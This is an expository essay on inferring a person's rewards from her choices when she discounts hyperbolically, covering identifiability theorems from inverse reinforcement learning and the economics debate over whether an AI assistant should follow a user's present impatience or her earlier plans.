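|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 now or 0.2 later | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.18 | Now |
| 1.2 now or 2 later | 1.2 and 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 and 1.8 | Later |

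In a softmax model, choice frequencies depend only on the difference between the two values. With α = 1, she takes the immediate reward about 55 percent of the time under either pair, so observing the same choice more times won't show which pair is true. Yet a planner with γ = 0.9 should take the immediate reward if the first pair is true and wait if the second is.

Many other pairs of rewards also fit the behaviour. If the later reward is b, an immediate reward of 0.2 + b/2 always produces the same gap, and the planner should wait whenever b is above 0.5. This is partial identifiability, in which several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, however much data there is.

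Her choice can distinguish the two pairs if she makes it in advance. Suppose she must commit two steps before the sooner reward arrives and three steps before the later one. The first pair is then worth 0.3/3 = 0.1 and 0.2/4 = 0.05 to her, so she still leans towards the sooner reward. The second is worth 1.2/3 = 0.4 and 2/4 = 0.5, so she leans towards the later one. The difference in value at the advance choice and the difference at the original choice give the observer two equations for the two unknown rewards.

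An exponential demonstrator would reveal nothing new in this way, because two more steps of delay would multiply both of her values by γ². The observer can learn from the hyperbolic person's inconsistency, but needs a lot of data to do so. With α = 1, she takes the sooner reward 51 percent of the time if the first pair is true and 47.5 percent if the second is. The observer would need about 2,000 advance choices to tell the two pairs apart with a 5 percent risk of error. If her choices were much less noisy, with α = 10, about 20 would be enough.

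### Potential shaping

We can turn the first pair into the second by adding 0.9 to the immediate reward and 1.8 to the later one. She doesn't respond to the change because the two additions are worth the same to her. For exponential discounting, computer scientists call the general version of this change potential shaping, after a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. It starts with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

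R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Someone who discounts with γ₁ behaves the same way under R₁ and R₂. When she enters a state, she receives an extra γ₁ times its potential. When she leaves it one step later, she loses the full potential, but that loss is discounted by γ₁, so it cancels the gain. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy.

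A loan works the same way. Suppose that entering some state gives a reward of 900 and leaving it one step later gives a reward of −1,000. A person with γ₁ = 0.9 is indifferent to this loan, so her behaviour can't show whether her reward function contains it. But a planner with γ₂ = 0.89 would seek out the loan because it discounts the repayment to 890 and gains 10, while a planner with γ₂ = 0.91 would avoid the loan because it would lose 10.

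For any γ₂, we can split the change in reward into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential shaping for γ₂, so it doesn't affect the planner. The remaining term, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), acts as a bonus or penalty for entering s′. Since Φ can be as large as we like, this term can outweigh all the original rewards, even if the two discount factors are almost equal.

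### Assuming the wrong discount factor

The residue becomes a problem when an observer misjudges how a person discounts. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes one discount factor when the person uses another can't be sure of inferring a reward function with the right optimal policies, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The proof covers every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including perfect rationality and the softmax model.

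Other mistakes do much less harm. An observer with the wrong α still learns a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. The softmax model finds the optimal policies for anyone who takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes. It can therefore find them even if it is quite wrong about how people make errors, but not if γ is wrong. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity to γ surprising, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to work out afterwards which value a person used.

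They had presumed that an almost correct γ would lead to similar policies. Their next paper on the subject, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions after removing differences that can't affect how they rank policies, such as potential shaping and overall scale. A distance of 0 means they rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an estimate at that distance from the true reward function is close to useless.

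According to Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper, if γ₁ ≠ γ₂, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, however close the two discount factors are. Any reward function can be shaped with the person's own γ₁ in two ways, once with a huge potential and once with the same potential negated. She behaves identically in both cases, so the observer makes the same estimate. But for a planner with a different discount factor, the residues dominate and point in opposite directions, so the two reward functions are almost 1 apart. No single estimate can be much closer than 0.5 to both.

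The same problem arises if the observer's model is right but the planner uses a different γ. The choices of a person who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.8 don't reveal the best policy for γ = 0.9, even to an observer who knows her discount factor. The planner could avoid this problem by using γ = 0.8. It can't do the same for a person who discounts hyperbolically, because no single γ matches her weights at every delay.

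### What a hyperbolic person's choices determine

Skalse and Abate's 2025 paper extends this analysis to any discount function. Here, Q(s, a) is the value that a naive or sophisticated person in state s assigns to taking action a, given what she expects to do afterwards.

Theorem 5 says that for every reward function R₁ and every potential function Φ, there is another reward function R₂ for which

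Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

in every state and for every action. This holds for naive and for sophisticated people, though each may need a different R₂. Theorem 6 says that two reward functions lead to the same softmax behaviour in a sophisticated person exactly when they are related in this way, and Theorem 7 says the same for a naive person. The reason is that softmax frequencies don't change when the values of all the actions in a state rise or fall by the same amount, and any other change in the values does affect them. Unlimited data therefore reveals how much better one action is than another in each state, as she sees it, and nothing more.

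The gym example shows how to find such an R₂. With the original rewards, a naive person with k = 1 values joining at 1 and, once she has joined, exercising at −1. Going home is always worth 0. With α = 1, she joins 73 percent of the time and, after joining, exercises 27 percent of the time.

Suppose instead that the benefits are worth only 2. We can work backwards to find rewards that leave her behaviour unchanged. The benefits come one step after the exercise, so they add 1 to its value, and exercising must have a reward of −2 to be worth −1 overall. In the first state, she would value exercising and enjoying the benefits at −2/2 + 2/3 ≈ −0.33, so she would plan to go home after joining. For joining to be worth 1, its own reward must then be 1.

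| | Joining | Exercising | Benefits | Best policy with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1 | −16 | 30 | Join and exercise |
| Alternative rewards | 1 | −2 | 2 | Join and go home |

The first person would gain a great deal from exercise but keeps putting it off. The second enjoys signing up but gets too little from exercise to make it worthwhile. An assistant that sees only how often they sign up and exercise can't tell them apart, though it should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone.

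For exponential discounting, the formula for potential shaping gives R₂ directly. Skalse and Abate point out that other discount functions have no simple formula because the Bellman equation doesn't hold. We therefore have to work backwards from the end of the episode, as above. They also give no equivalent of Theorems 6 and 7 for a resolute person. Her values depend on how much time has passed, but the reward function can't, so for some choices of Φ there may be no R₂.

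### Planning with a different discount function

Theorems 8 and 9 concern a planner that discounts the learned rewards differently. Let f be the softmax rule the person follows, with discount function d₁, and let g be a softmax rule with discount function d₂. Either rule can be resolute, naive or sophisticated.

According to Theorem 8, unless d₁(t) = d₂(t) at every delay that can occur, there is an episodic environment in which every reward function R₁ has a counterpart R₂ such that

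f(R₁) = f(R₂) but g(R₁) ≠ g(R₂)

The person would behave the same way under both reward functions, but the planner would behave differently. The theorem also covers a planner that follows the optimal exponential policy without noise. Unless d₁(t) = γᵗ at every possible delay, we can choose R₂ so that its optimal policies for γ differ from those of R₁.

The proof uses an environment where the person makes one choice, either to end the episode immediately or to set off along a chain of states. Skalse and Abate add x to the reward for ending the episode and x/d₁(t) to the reward t steps along the chain. Both additions are worth x to her, so her behaviour doesn't change. But the exponential planner values the second one at x·γᵗ/d₁(t). With k = 1, γ = 0.9 and a delay of ten steps, the later addition is 11x, which the planner values at about 3.8x. A large enough positive x therefore makes the planner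 prefer the chain, and a large enough negative x makes it prefer to end the episode.

Theorem 8 promises only that some environment of this kind exists. Theorem 9 applies to every episodic environment in which at least one action affects the chance of reaching some state before the episode ends, which includes almost any environment of interest. It says that R₁ has a counterpart R₂ as above unless

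d₁(1)/d₁(0) = d₂(1)/d₂(0)

For a planner that follows the optimal exponential policy, the exception is γ = d₁(1)/d₁(0). The proof uses another loan, which adds x to the reward for entering a suitable state and subtracts x/d₁(1) from the reward for leaving it. A person with k = 1 is indifferent to gaining 1 now and losing 2 a step later. A planner with γ = 0.9 discounts the later loss to 1.8, so it values the loan at −0.8.

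Skalse and Abate state Theorem 9 for all three kinds of policy, but it seems too strong for resolute people. If a resolute person faces a choice at the start of some episodes and two steps into others, she weighs it differently in the two cases. The observer then gets the same two gaps that separated the pairs of rewards at the beginning of this section. Naive and sophisticated people restart their discounting whenever they reach the choice, so they don't provide this extra information.

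For them, the choice made in advance separated the two pairs only because we assumed that the waiting steps carry no reward. If each of those steps could also carry an unknown positive or negative reward, the ambiguity would return.

### The discount factor that Theorem 9 spares

For a hyperbolic person, d(1)/d(0) is 1/(1 + k), so the only discount factor that escapes Theorem 9 is

γ = 1/(1 + k)

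Moore and colleagues recommend this γ for deciding when to nudge someone. When k = 1, it is 0.5, and a planner that used it would discount tomorrow as steeply as the person does, but next year more steeply than she does.

A smaller k makes the γ that escapes the theorem look more reasonable, but only over short periods. With k = 0.005 per day, as for Halevy's students, this γ gives a benefit twenty years away a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 0.027 under hyperbolic discounting. The weight also depends on the length of a step. If a step is a year instead of a day, the same person has k ≈ 1.8 per step, and the corresponding γ gives a benefit one year away a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.16.

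Nor does escaping Theorem 9 make this γ safe. It equals the person's weight at a delay of one step but not at a delay of two, so Theorem 8 still applies. Suppose a person with k = 1 chooses between a reward now and one two steps later:

| Rewards | Her values | Values with γ = 0.5 | Better choice with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 now or 1.2 later | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.3 | Later |
| 1.8 now or 6 later | 1.8 and 2 | 1.8 and 1.5 | Now |

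She prefers the later reward by 0.2 in both cases, so her choice frequencies are again identical and don't determine whether a planner with γ = 0.5 should wait.

A designer who wants a patient planner therefore faces a trade-off. With γ close to 1, the planner gives distant benefits substantial weight, but the designer may be unable to infer from the person's behaviour which policy is best for that γ. Lowering γ to 1/(1 + k) makes the person's behaviour more informative about one-step trade-offs, but the planner then gives distant benefits little weight.

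### How much the theorems rule out

These demonstrations show what can go wrong, but not how often it will. For every R₁ there is a troublesome R₂, but a learning algorithm need not choose it, and R₂ may be a very strange account of a person. Many of the counterexamples rely on large rewards and penalties that cancel at exactly the person's discount rate. Few people would have such a reward function, and an algorithm that favours simple explanations would rarely infer one. The two-reward and gym examples are more worrying because all their rewards are modest.

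The 2024 paper also sets a very strict standard. By its Theorem 3, no continuous behavioural model, meaning one where small changes in rewards produce small changes in behaviour, can guarantee a good estimate if the observed choice frequencies are even slightly wrong. The simplest counterexample is a person who cares so little about anything that she acts almost at random. Reversing all her preferences would hardly change her behaviour. The theorem applies even when the observer knows exactly how she discounts, so failing to meet the standard doesn't show that a method is useless in practice. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition considers the worst case, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to violate it.

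In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did well. This is compatible with the theorems because the simulations covered a limited set of reward functions and measured typical errors. Neither the simulations nor the theorems show how large the errors would be for real people.

Most of the 2025 results also rely on a fixed limit on episode length. Skalse and Abate extend some of them to episodes that are certain to end eventually, such as one that lasts until a coin lands heads, but not to tasks that never end.

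A fixed limit also means that a person cannot visit the same state twice in an episode, since she could otherwise go in circles forever. If she goes to the gym on Monday and again on Thursday, these must be different states in the model, and the theorems allow exercise to have a different reward on each day. But exercise is probably about as tiring on Thursday as on Monday, and an observer who assumes that the rewards are similar can rule out many of the alternatives.

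The theorems assume no such knowledge about rewards, and a strong enough restriction on the reward function can remove the problem. Skalse and Abate give the extreme case of a reward function that rewards only one particular transition. A wrong γ then does no harm, because there are no earlier and later rewards to trade off against each other, so γ doesn't affect which policy is best. But a restriction helps only if the person's real reward function satisfies it. For example, a rule that only the final outcome matters would leave out the effort of exercising.

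### More environments and more people

One remedy is to watch the person in several environments. In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed that combining environments can reduce the ambiguity (recounted in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). They analysed people who discount exponentially and balance reward against keeping their behaviour random, but the idea carries over to the two-reward example, where the advance choice is a second environment with the same two rewards at different delays.

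The second environment also makes the observer less dependent on knowing k exactly. Suppose the true rewards are 1.2 and 2, with k = 1, and the observer has measured gaps of 0.2 in the immediate choice and −0.1 in the advance one. Its estimate depends on the k it assumes:

| Assumed k | Estimated rewards, now and later | Better choice with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 and 3 | Later |
| 1 | 1.2 and 2 | Later |
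| 1.5 | 0.93 and 1.83 | Later |

The estimated rewards vary considerably, but the planner makes the right choice every time. If the true rewards are 0.3 and 0.2, it also correctly chooses the immediate reward for all three values of k, although only narrowly for k = 0.5. Despite the worst-case theorems, small errors in the discount function are manageable here because the observer has only two rewards to estimate and knows that they are the same in both environments.

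Watching several people who discount differently can have the same effect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* cites earlier proofs that an observer can recover rewards up to a constant by watching two exponential experts who have the same rewards and different, known discount factors. If the observer gets the discount factors wrong, it may find no reward function that explains everyone's behaviour, or exactly one, which may be wrong. The first outcome exposes the mistake. In the paper's experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors could explain all the behaviour, so the observer could often identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

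This method seems promising for experts who share a goal, such as doctors deciding when to take patients off a ventilator. It is less suitable for a personal assistant, because two people who discount differently may also differ in how much they value their health or dislike exercise, and the method would attribute those differences to their patience.

The observer can't avoid these assumptions by learning everything from one record of behaviour. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a system that tries to learn a person's rewards and her behavioural model together, preferring the simplest combination, will always find degenerate solutions that fit just as well. For example, we can explain any behaviour by assuming that the person is perfectly rational and that her rewards favour exactly what she did.

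### Using a prior

An observer can also start with a prior, a judgement of how probable each reward function is before seeing any behaviour. In the two-reward example, suppose the observer considers every value between 0 and 2 equally likely for each reward. After it measures the gap of 0.2, the later reward b is still equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Waiting is better for a planner with γ = 0.9 whenever b is above 0.5, so there is a 75 percent probability that the planner should wait. On average, waiting is worth 0.2 more than taking the immediate reward.

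The planner now has a clear answer, which is the opposite of what the person most often does, but it depends heavily on the observer's prior. If the observer had thought that neither reward could be above 0.4, the planner would have concluded from the same behaviour that it should never wait. More data about this choice wouldn't bring observers with these two priors any closer together, although in many other statistical problems a lot of data makes the prior almost irrelevant.

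Skalse and Abate explain when a prior is enough for a guarantee. Suppose there is at least a 95 percent chance that the true reward function belongs to some set of plausible ones, and the algorithm always picks its estimate from that set when it can. If all members of the set that fit the same behaviour have the same optimal policies, the estimate will have the right optimal policies at least 95 percent of the time. It is difficult to find a set small enough to meet this condition but large enough to include most people's reward functions.

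A planner without a trustworthy prior can still compare how much reward each mistake would lose. If it considers only the two original pairs, waiting when it should have taken the immediate reward loses 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.12, and taking the immediate reward when it should have waited loses 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. A cautious planner would therefore wait. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward function, in addition to improving the inference.

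### Asking the person

They also suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of data. In 2018, for example, Borja Ibarz and colleagues used both demonstrations and people's stated preferences to train agents to play Atari games. The most useful questions to ask a person who discounts hyperbolically are those in which delay matters little or not at all.

The observer could ask which of two rewards she would prefer if she could have either immediately. Suppose α = 1. If the rewards are 0.3 and 0.2, she would choose the first about 52 percent of the time. If they are 1.2 and 2, she would choose the first only 31 percent of the time. The observer could tell the two cases apart with about 50 answers, instead of about 2,000 advance choices. Many rewards can't arrive immediately, though. The assistant can't offer its user the health benefits of a year's exercise today, so she would have to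 imagine them, and she might do so badly.

Another option is to ask about choices in the distant future. Skalse and Abate prove that if one policy has a higher total undiscounted reward than another, a hyperbolic discounter will also prefer it if she considers the choice far enough in advance. An exponential planner will prefer it too, if γ is close enough to 1. Her preferences about the distant future therefore indicate which policy a very patient exponential planner would choose. With rewards of 1.2 and 2, one extra step of delay is enough for her to prefer the later reward.

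The theorem doesn't establish how far in advance is far enough, because that depends on the rewards the observer is trying to learn. Under the softmax model, her answers also become less informative as the delay grows. A year in advance, with daily steps, the discounted values of the rewards 1.2 and 2 differ by only about 0.002, so she would choose the later reward 50.05 percent of the time. The observer would need more than two million answers to distinguish this from guessing.

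That prediction probably exaggerates the problem. Almost everyone answers the same way when given Ainslie's choice between $50 in four years and $100 in six. This suggests that the noise in people's choices doesn't stay fixed as the values shrink, so an observer learning from distant choices needs a better model of noise as well as a good discount function.

A person's answers to questions are also behaviour, so the observer needs a model of how they relate to her rewards. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, for example, people's preferences depended on whether they chose or bid. A person may also say that she wants to exercise because it sounds better than the truth. But such errors differ from those in her everyday choices, so her answers can help to rule out reward functions that those choices can't. In the gym example, the assistant could ask its user whether she joined because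 she hopes to get fit or because she likes signing up.

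## Whose time preference the policy should follow

An assistant that knew exactly what rest and health are worth to its user would still have to decide how much her impatience should count. Suppose she can either rest this evening, which is worth 6 to her, or go for a walk, which brings a health benefit worth 10 in twenty years. Like the person in the cinema stories, she discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. A week in advance, she values the rest at 3 and the walk at 5, so she plans to walk. When the evening comes, she values the rest at 6 and the walk still at 5, so she rests.

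The case for giving her an exponential planner with a high γ runs roughly like this:

- Her impatience this evening is a mistake.
- The plan she made in advance shows what she values.
- An agent acting for her should pursue what she values, so it should follow that plan.

All three steps can be disputed. Even if we accept them, we need another step to get from her plan to a value of γ.

### The long-run criterion

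O'Donoghue and Rabin judge how well off a present-biased person is by setting β to 1 and leaving δ unchanged. Economists call this the long-run criterion. Under it, the walk is worth 10 and the rest is worth 6, so the walk is better on any date. According to *O’Donoghue and Rabin 2003 on paternalism* (2015), an outline of their 2003 article, they treat the preference for immediate gratification as an error. They thought it absurd to assume that piling up consumer debt or becoming a heroin addict must be best for people merely because they chose it.

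O'Donoghue and Rabin's remedies leave some of the decision to the people concerned. In *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, they find that taxing goods people over-consume and returning the proceeds to consumers can generally make people better off overall. In some cases "sin licenses" work better, because they lead people to choose in advance how much they will consume.

For a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, the long-run criterion is exponential discounting with γ = δ. A true hyperbolic discounter has no δ, and her long-run discount factor depends on how far ahead she looks. With k = 0.005 per day, as for Halevy's students, she discounts a one-year wait by 65 percent if it starts today, by 39 percent if it starts in a year, and by about 5 percent if it starts in twenty years. Her long-run γ could therefore be 0.61 or 0.95 per year, and it approaches 1 as she looks further ahead.

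### People who restrict themselves

People take steps against their own impatience, which is some of the best evidence that they don't want it. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) cites two early studies. In 1998 Klaus Wertenbroch found that people buy tempting goods in smaller quantities even when larger ones are cheaper per unit. In 2002 he and Dan Ariely let students decide whether to set themselves deadlines for class assignments, and many did. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) add that people who are aware of their present bias may choose to receive money later, as Strotz did with his salary.

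This evidence covers only some people, and few of the smokers mentioned earlier took up the savings account meant to help them quit. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, also point out a problem with using this evidence to decide between a plan and a later change of mind. A person has to commit before the temptation arrives. If we ask the assistant's user on Monday whether Monday's plan or Thursday's choice should count, she answers in the same frame of mind in which she made the plan, so we can't learn from her answer whether that frame of mind is the better guide.

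### The case against any preference for sooner

Some philosophers and economists have held that impatience is a mistake, whatever the impatient person thinks of it. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick argued that a mere difference in time is no reason to care more about one moment's experience than another's, although uncertainty can be one. Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), thought that people prefer present pleasures to equal future ones only because their "telescopic faculty is defective", which makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

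These arguments support a γ of 1, or very close to 1 if we allow for a small risk that the future never comes. They don't favor exponential over hyperbolic discounting, because a hyperbolic discounter can be more patient than an exponential one, and the two forms are the same only when neither discounts.

Ramsey had a separate reason for preferring a constant rate. Later in the same article, he allowed for some discounting and pointed out that under a varying rate, people alive in 2000 would weigh 2000 against 2050 differently from how his contemporaries did. This is the consistency argument that Strotz made 27 years later.

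Sidgwick also saw a weakness in the demand for equal concern. We can ask an egoist who won't make sacrifices for other people why he should make them for his future self. Derek Parfit developed this thought in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If what matters is how closely memory, character and aims connect us to our later selves, and these connections weaken over the years, it may not be irrational to care less about oneself at 70. But Parfit added that great imprudence might then be morally wrong, as harming someone else is. On that view, the assistant would have a reason to protect the user's health at 70 even if it is rational for her to neglect it.

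### When two choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel try to judge what is best for people from their choices alone, without assuming hidden "true" preferences. In their framework, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They treat the date of the choice as an "ancillary condition", which may affect what she chooses but not what a planner should count as good for her.

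If the user could choose only a week ahead or this evening, she would rest on both occasions for a health benefit below 6 and walk on both for one above 12. Between 6 and 12, her choices conflict and neither option counts as better. The benefit here is 10, so the assistant can't use her choices to decide between resting and walking.

Some people would trust the advance choice, because she made it away from the temptation. Others would trust this evening's choice, because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices can't settle this dispute.

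Bernheim and Rangel's criterion becomes very weak over long periods because it covers every way a person might reach a decision, including through a series of small ones. In the earlier cinema coupon story, the sophisticated person gave up a film worth 13 for one worth 3, so by this standard the film worth 13 is not better for her. With β = 0.95, δ = 1 and daily steps, a benefit a year away would have to be about 135 million times as large as an immediate reward to count as better. They concede that with short time steps the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

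One proposed way to sharpen the welfare criterion is to ignore decisions that people make in stages and count only those they settle all at once. For ordinary saving problems, the best plan is then the one the person prefers at the start. If the first period is short, this is close to the plan that is best by the long-run criterion. This partly supports following her first plan. The starting date is special because nobody can observe what she would later choose for her own past, so her later preferences about the whole plan are unknown. However, once a later period arrives, other plans can also count as optimal.

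Another way is to follow the preference the user holds most often. The user would have chosen the walk on any earlier day, and chooses the rest only this evening. Bernheim and Rangel object that the result depends on how we count. People may face immediate choices more often than advance ones, and they may judge best in a rare situation.

They would override a choice if there were independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. A false forecast is also a misunderstanding of this kind, but impatience alone is not. The naive gym member wrongly expected to exercise, so by this standard joining the gym is the suspect choice. Staying at home would also be suspect if she did so because she wrongly believed she would go tomorrow.

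### Temptation as a cost

Gul and Pesendorfer think that the user has the same preferences on Monday and this evening, and that these preferences cover the options she could have taken as well as the one she takes. Suppose someone resolves not to smoke, is later offered a cigarette unexpectedly, and accepts. She may, without inconsistency, prefer to smoke when cigarettes are available and also prefer that they weren't available.

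In their model, each option x has a value u(x) when it is the only one available, and a degree of temptation v(x). A set of options A is worth

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x)

where each maximum is over the options in A. She picks the option with the highest u + v, and the cost of self-control is the temptation she forgoes. Let the walk have u = 10 and v = 0, and let the rest have u = 6 and a temptation of either 3 or 5. The last row adds a case in which someone pressures her into walking when she would have given in.

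| Situation this evening | What she does | How well off she is |
|---|---|---|
| Only the walk is available | Walks | 10 |
| Both available, temptation of 3 | Walks | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Both available, temptation of 5 | Rests | 6 |
| Both available, temptation of 5, under pressure | Walks | 10 − 5 = 5 |

An assistant that badgers her into keeping her plan could therefore leave her worse off than one that lets her rest. It would do better to prevent the temptation, for instance by arranging a walk with a friend straight after work.

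A restriction can help someone whose behaviour it doesn't change. Gul and Pesendorfer show that a small compulsory pension contribution can benefit a person who would have saved anyway, because it reduces the amount she is tempted to spend. This holds only if the pension's return isn't too far below what her own savings would earn.

They also object to judging policies by the preferences a person had at the start. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi had calculated that high cigarette taxes would make smokers better off by that standard. But the smokers might well vote against the tax, and the earlier self who benefits is "long dead". Requiring a policy to benefit the person at every date is also flawed, because it can rule out taxes that she would have welcomed before she started smoking.

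Their account doesn't fully justify this evening's choice, though, because the walk is still worth more than the rest when she doesn't have to resist anything. An assistant that accepted the account would still try to get her to walk, but it would count the effort of resisting as a real loss.

### Is the planning self the real one?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and then reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and that no psychological theory explains how such an inner agent would reason.

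One of Infante and colleagues' examples shows that plans, like impulses, can depend on a passing state. In an experiment, workers chose between fruit and junk food a week ahead. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. An assistant that follows a person's advance plan may therefore be following how hungry she was when she made it. Infante and colleagues agree that it seems irrational for the hour of the decision to matter, but that doesn't tell us whether the apple or the Mars bar is the right choice.

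In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that consistency is no reason to favour the lower of a person's two conflicting discount rates, because she would become consistent by acting on either. They add that she may already have private rules for controlling herself, in which case an outsider who corrects for her full bias will correct too much.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that we can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but the attitudes of someone who planned to walk would also fit together if she gave up the plan. Engelen and Ivanković, in *What I Really, Really Want*, offer a reason to keep the plan. They argue that someone who is really committed to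 a healthier life but too sluggish to go for a run fails to satisfy her true preferences. That gives authority to the plans she is committed to, but not to everything she said on Monday.

A related dispute is over Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's promise in *Nudge* to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016) argues that they switch between a reading of this phrase that covers many policies but no longer rules out paternalism, and a more meaningful one that covers far fewer. According to the outline *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), he also holds that if someone's preferences depend on the context, we can't use them to decide which context she should choose in.

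Sunstein (2024) answers that problems of self-control clearly meet the standard, and that surveys in many countries show that people want nudges towards healthy lifestyles. The surveys are good evidence that people share the aim, but weaker evidence that this user wants anyone to overrule her this evening, since respondents typically answer when they aren't facing the temptation. Sunstein suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or looking at what well-informed people actively choose, when people's own judgement is unclear.

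### Four policies for an assistant

A designer could respond to all this in at least four ways:

| Policy | What the assistant does this evening | Whose view of time decides |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate her | Lets her rest | Hers now |
| Follow her first plan | Arranges the walk | Hers a week ago |
| Optimise the learned reward with a chosen γ | Depends on γ | Whoever sets γ |
| Ask her | Depends on when it asks | Hers, when it asks |

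If an assistant imitates a person, its designer doesn't have to judge the person's impatience, but the assistant also copies the rest of her behaviour, including buying a gym membership she doesn't use. It can't tell whether she needs a rest or will regret taking one.

Following her first plan gets her to the walk without exponential discounting, but it is hard to decide which plan counts and when it lapses. If she sprains her ankle or changes jobs, the assistant should revise the plan, since she would have planned differently had she known. It should be more cautious about a plan from years ago, because her values may have changed as well as her circumstances. In a more modest version, modeled on a sin license, she would renew her plan at regular intervals and the assistant would hold her to it only until the next renewal.

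Under the third policy, a small difference in γ can change the assistant's choice. If γ is 0.98 per year, the health benefit is now worth about 6.7 and the assistant chooses the walk. If γ is 0.95, the benefit is worth about 3.6 and the assistant chooses the rest. The choice changes at a γ of about 0.975. Both 0.98 and 0.95 look patient, yet an assistant with γ = 0.95 would let her rest even though her own plan, with δ = 1, was to walk. These figures also assume that the assistant has learned the rewards correctly, which may not be possible from her behaviour.

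In practice, the designer will probably set γ, perhaps to keep training stable. That gives the designer a good deal of influence over how users spend their time. Users could set γ themselves, but few people know what a γ of 0.95 per year would mean for their lives. It would be more useful to show them the plans that result from different values and let them pick one.

The conflict remains even if the assistant asks her, because she will choose the walk if asked on Monday and rest if asked this evening. But asking can reveal things that neither choice shows, such as whether she is ill or merely tired, and whether she regrets the evenings she spent at home. The assistant can also ask for a standing rule, such as "hold me to the walk unless I'm unwell". Bernheim and Rangel's point about advance choices applies to that rule too, but she wrote it herself and can change it. Asking takes her time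 and patience, so it makes sense to ask about recurring conflicts and important decisions rather than small choices such as snacks.

None of these policies follows automatically from a theory of welfare. Infante and colleagues distinguish what is good for a person from what a government should do about it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, for instance, accepts corrected preferences as a measure of welfare but has serious reservations about nudging people towards them. The same distinction applies to software. An assistant could conclude that the walk is better for its user and still leave the decision to her.

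### When impatience is part of the goal

Behaviour that looks biased may be information about the reward. The user's behaviour fits a present bias of β = 1/2 and a rest worth 6. It also fits no present bias and a rest that turned out to be worth 11, because she slept badly or her small children wanted her company. In that case, she planned the walk in good faith and was right to cancel it. An assistant that attributes the cancellation to present bias would send her out on an evening when staying at home was worth more to her. A designer can reduce this risk by including tiredness and family life in the state, but this covers only the reasons the designer thought of.

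A person may also care more about the near future on reflection, without any inconsistency. Suppose the user has savings to spend over twenty years at 3 percent interest, with logarithmic utility, and has a stable preference that corresponds to γ = 0.95 per year. She might want to travel while she is young, or feel less attached to the person she will be by then. A planner that uses γ = 1 instead gives her a quite different life:

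| Yearly γ | Spending in the first year | Spending in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.8% of her initial savings | 5.2% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Both plans are time consistent, so raising δ from 0.95 to 1 doesn't correct an inconsistency. It cuts her spending in the first year by more than a third so that she can spend more in later years, which she had deliberately chosen to value less. Sidgwick, Pigou and Ramsey would approve of the change, and she might too if she heard their arguments. But a designer who makes it without asking her replaces her goal with another. Setting β to 1 is easier to defend when she regrets her lapses, because it doesn't change δ, which reflects her considered view of how much the future matters.
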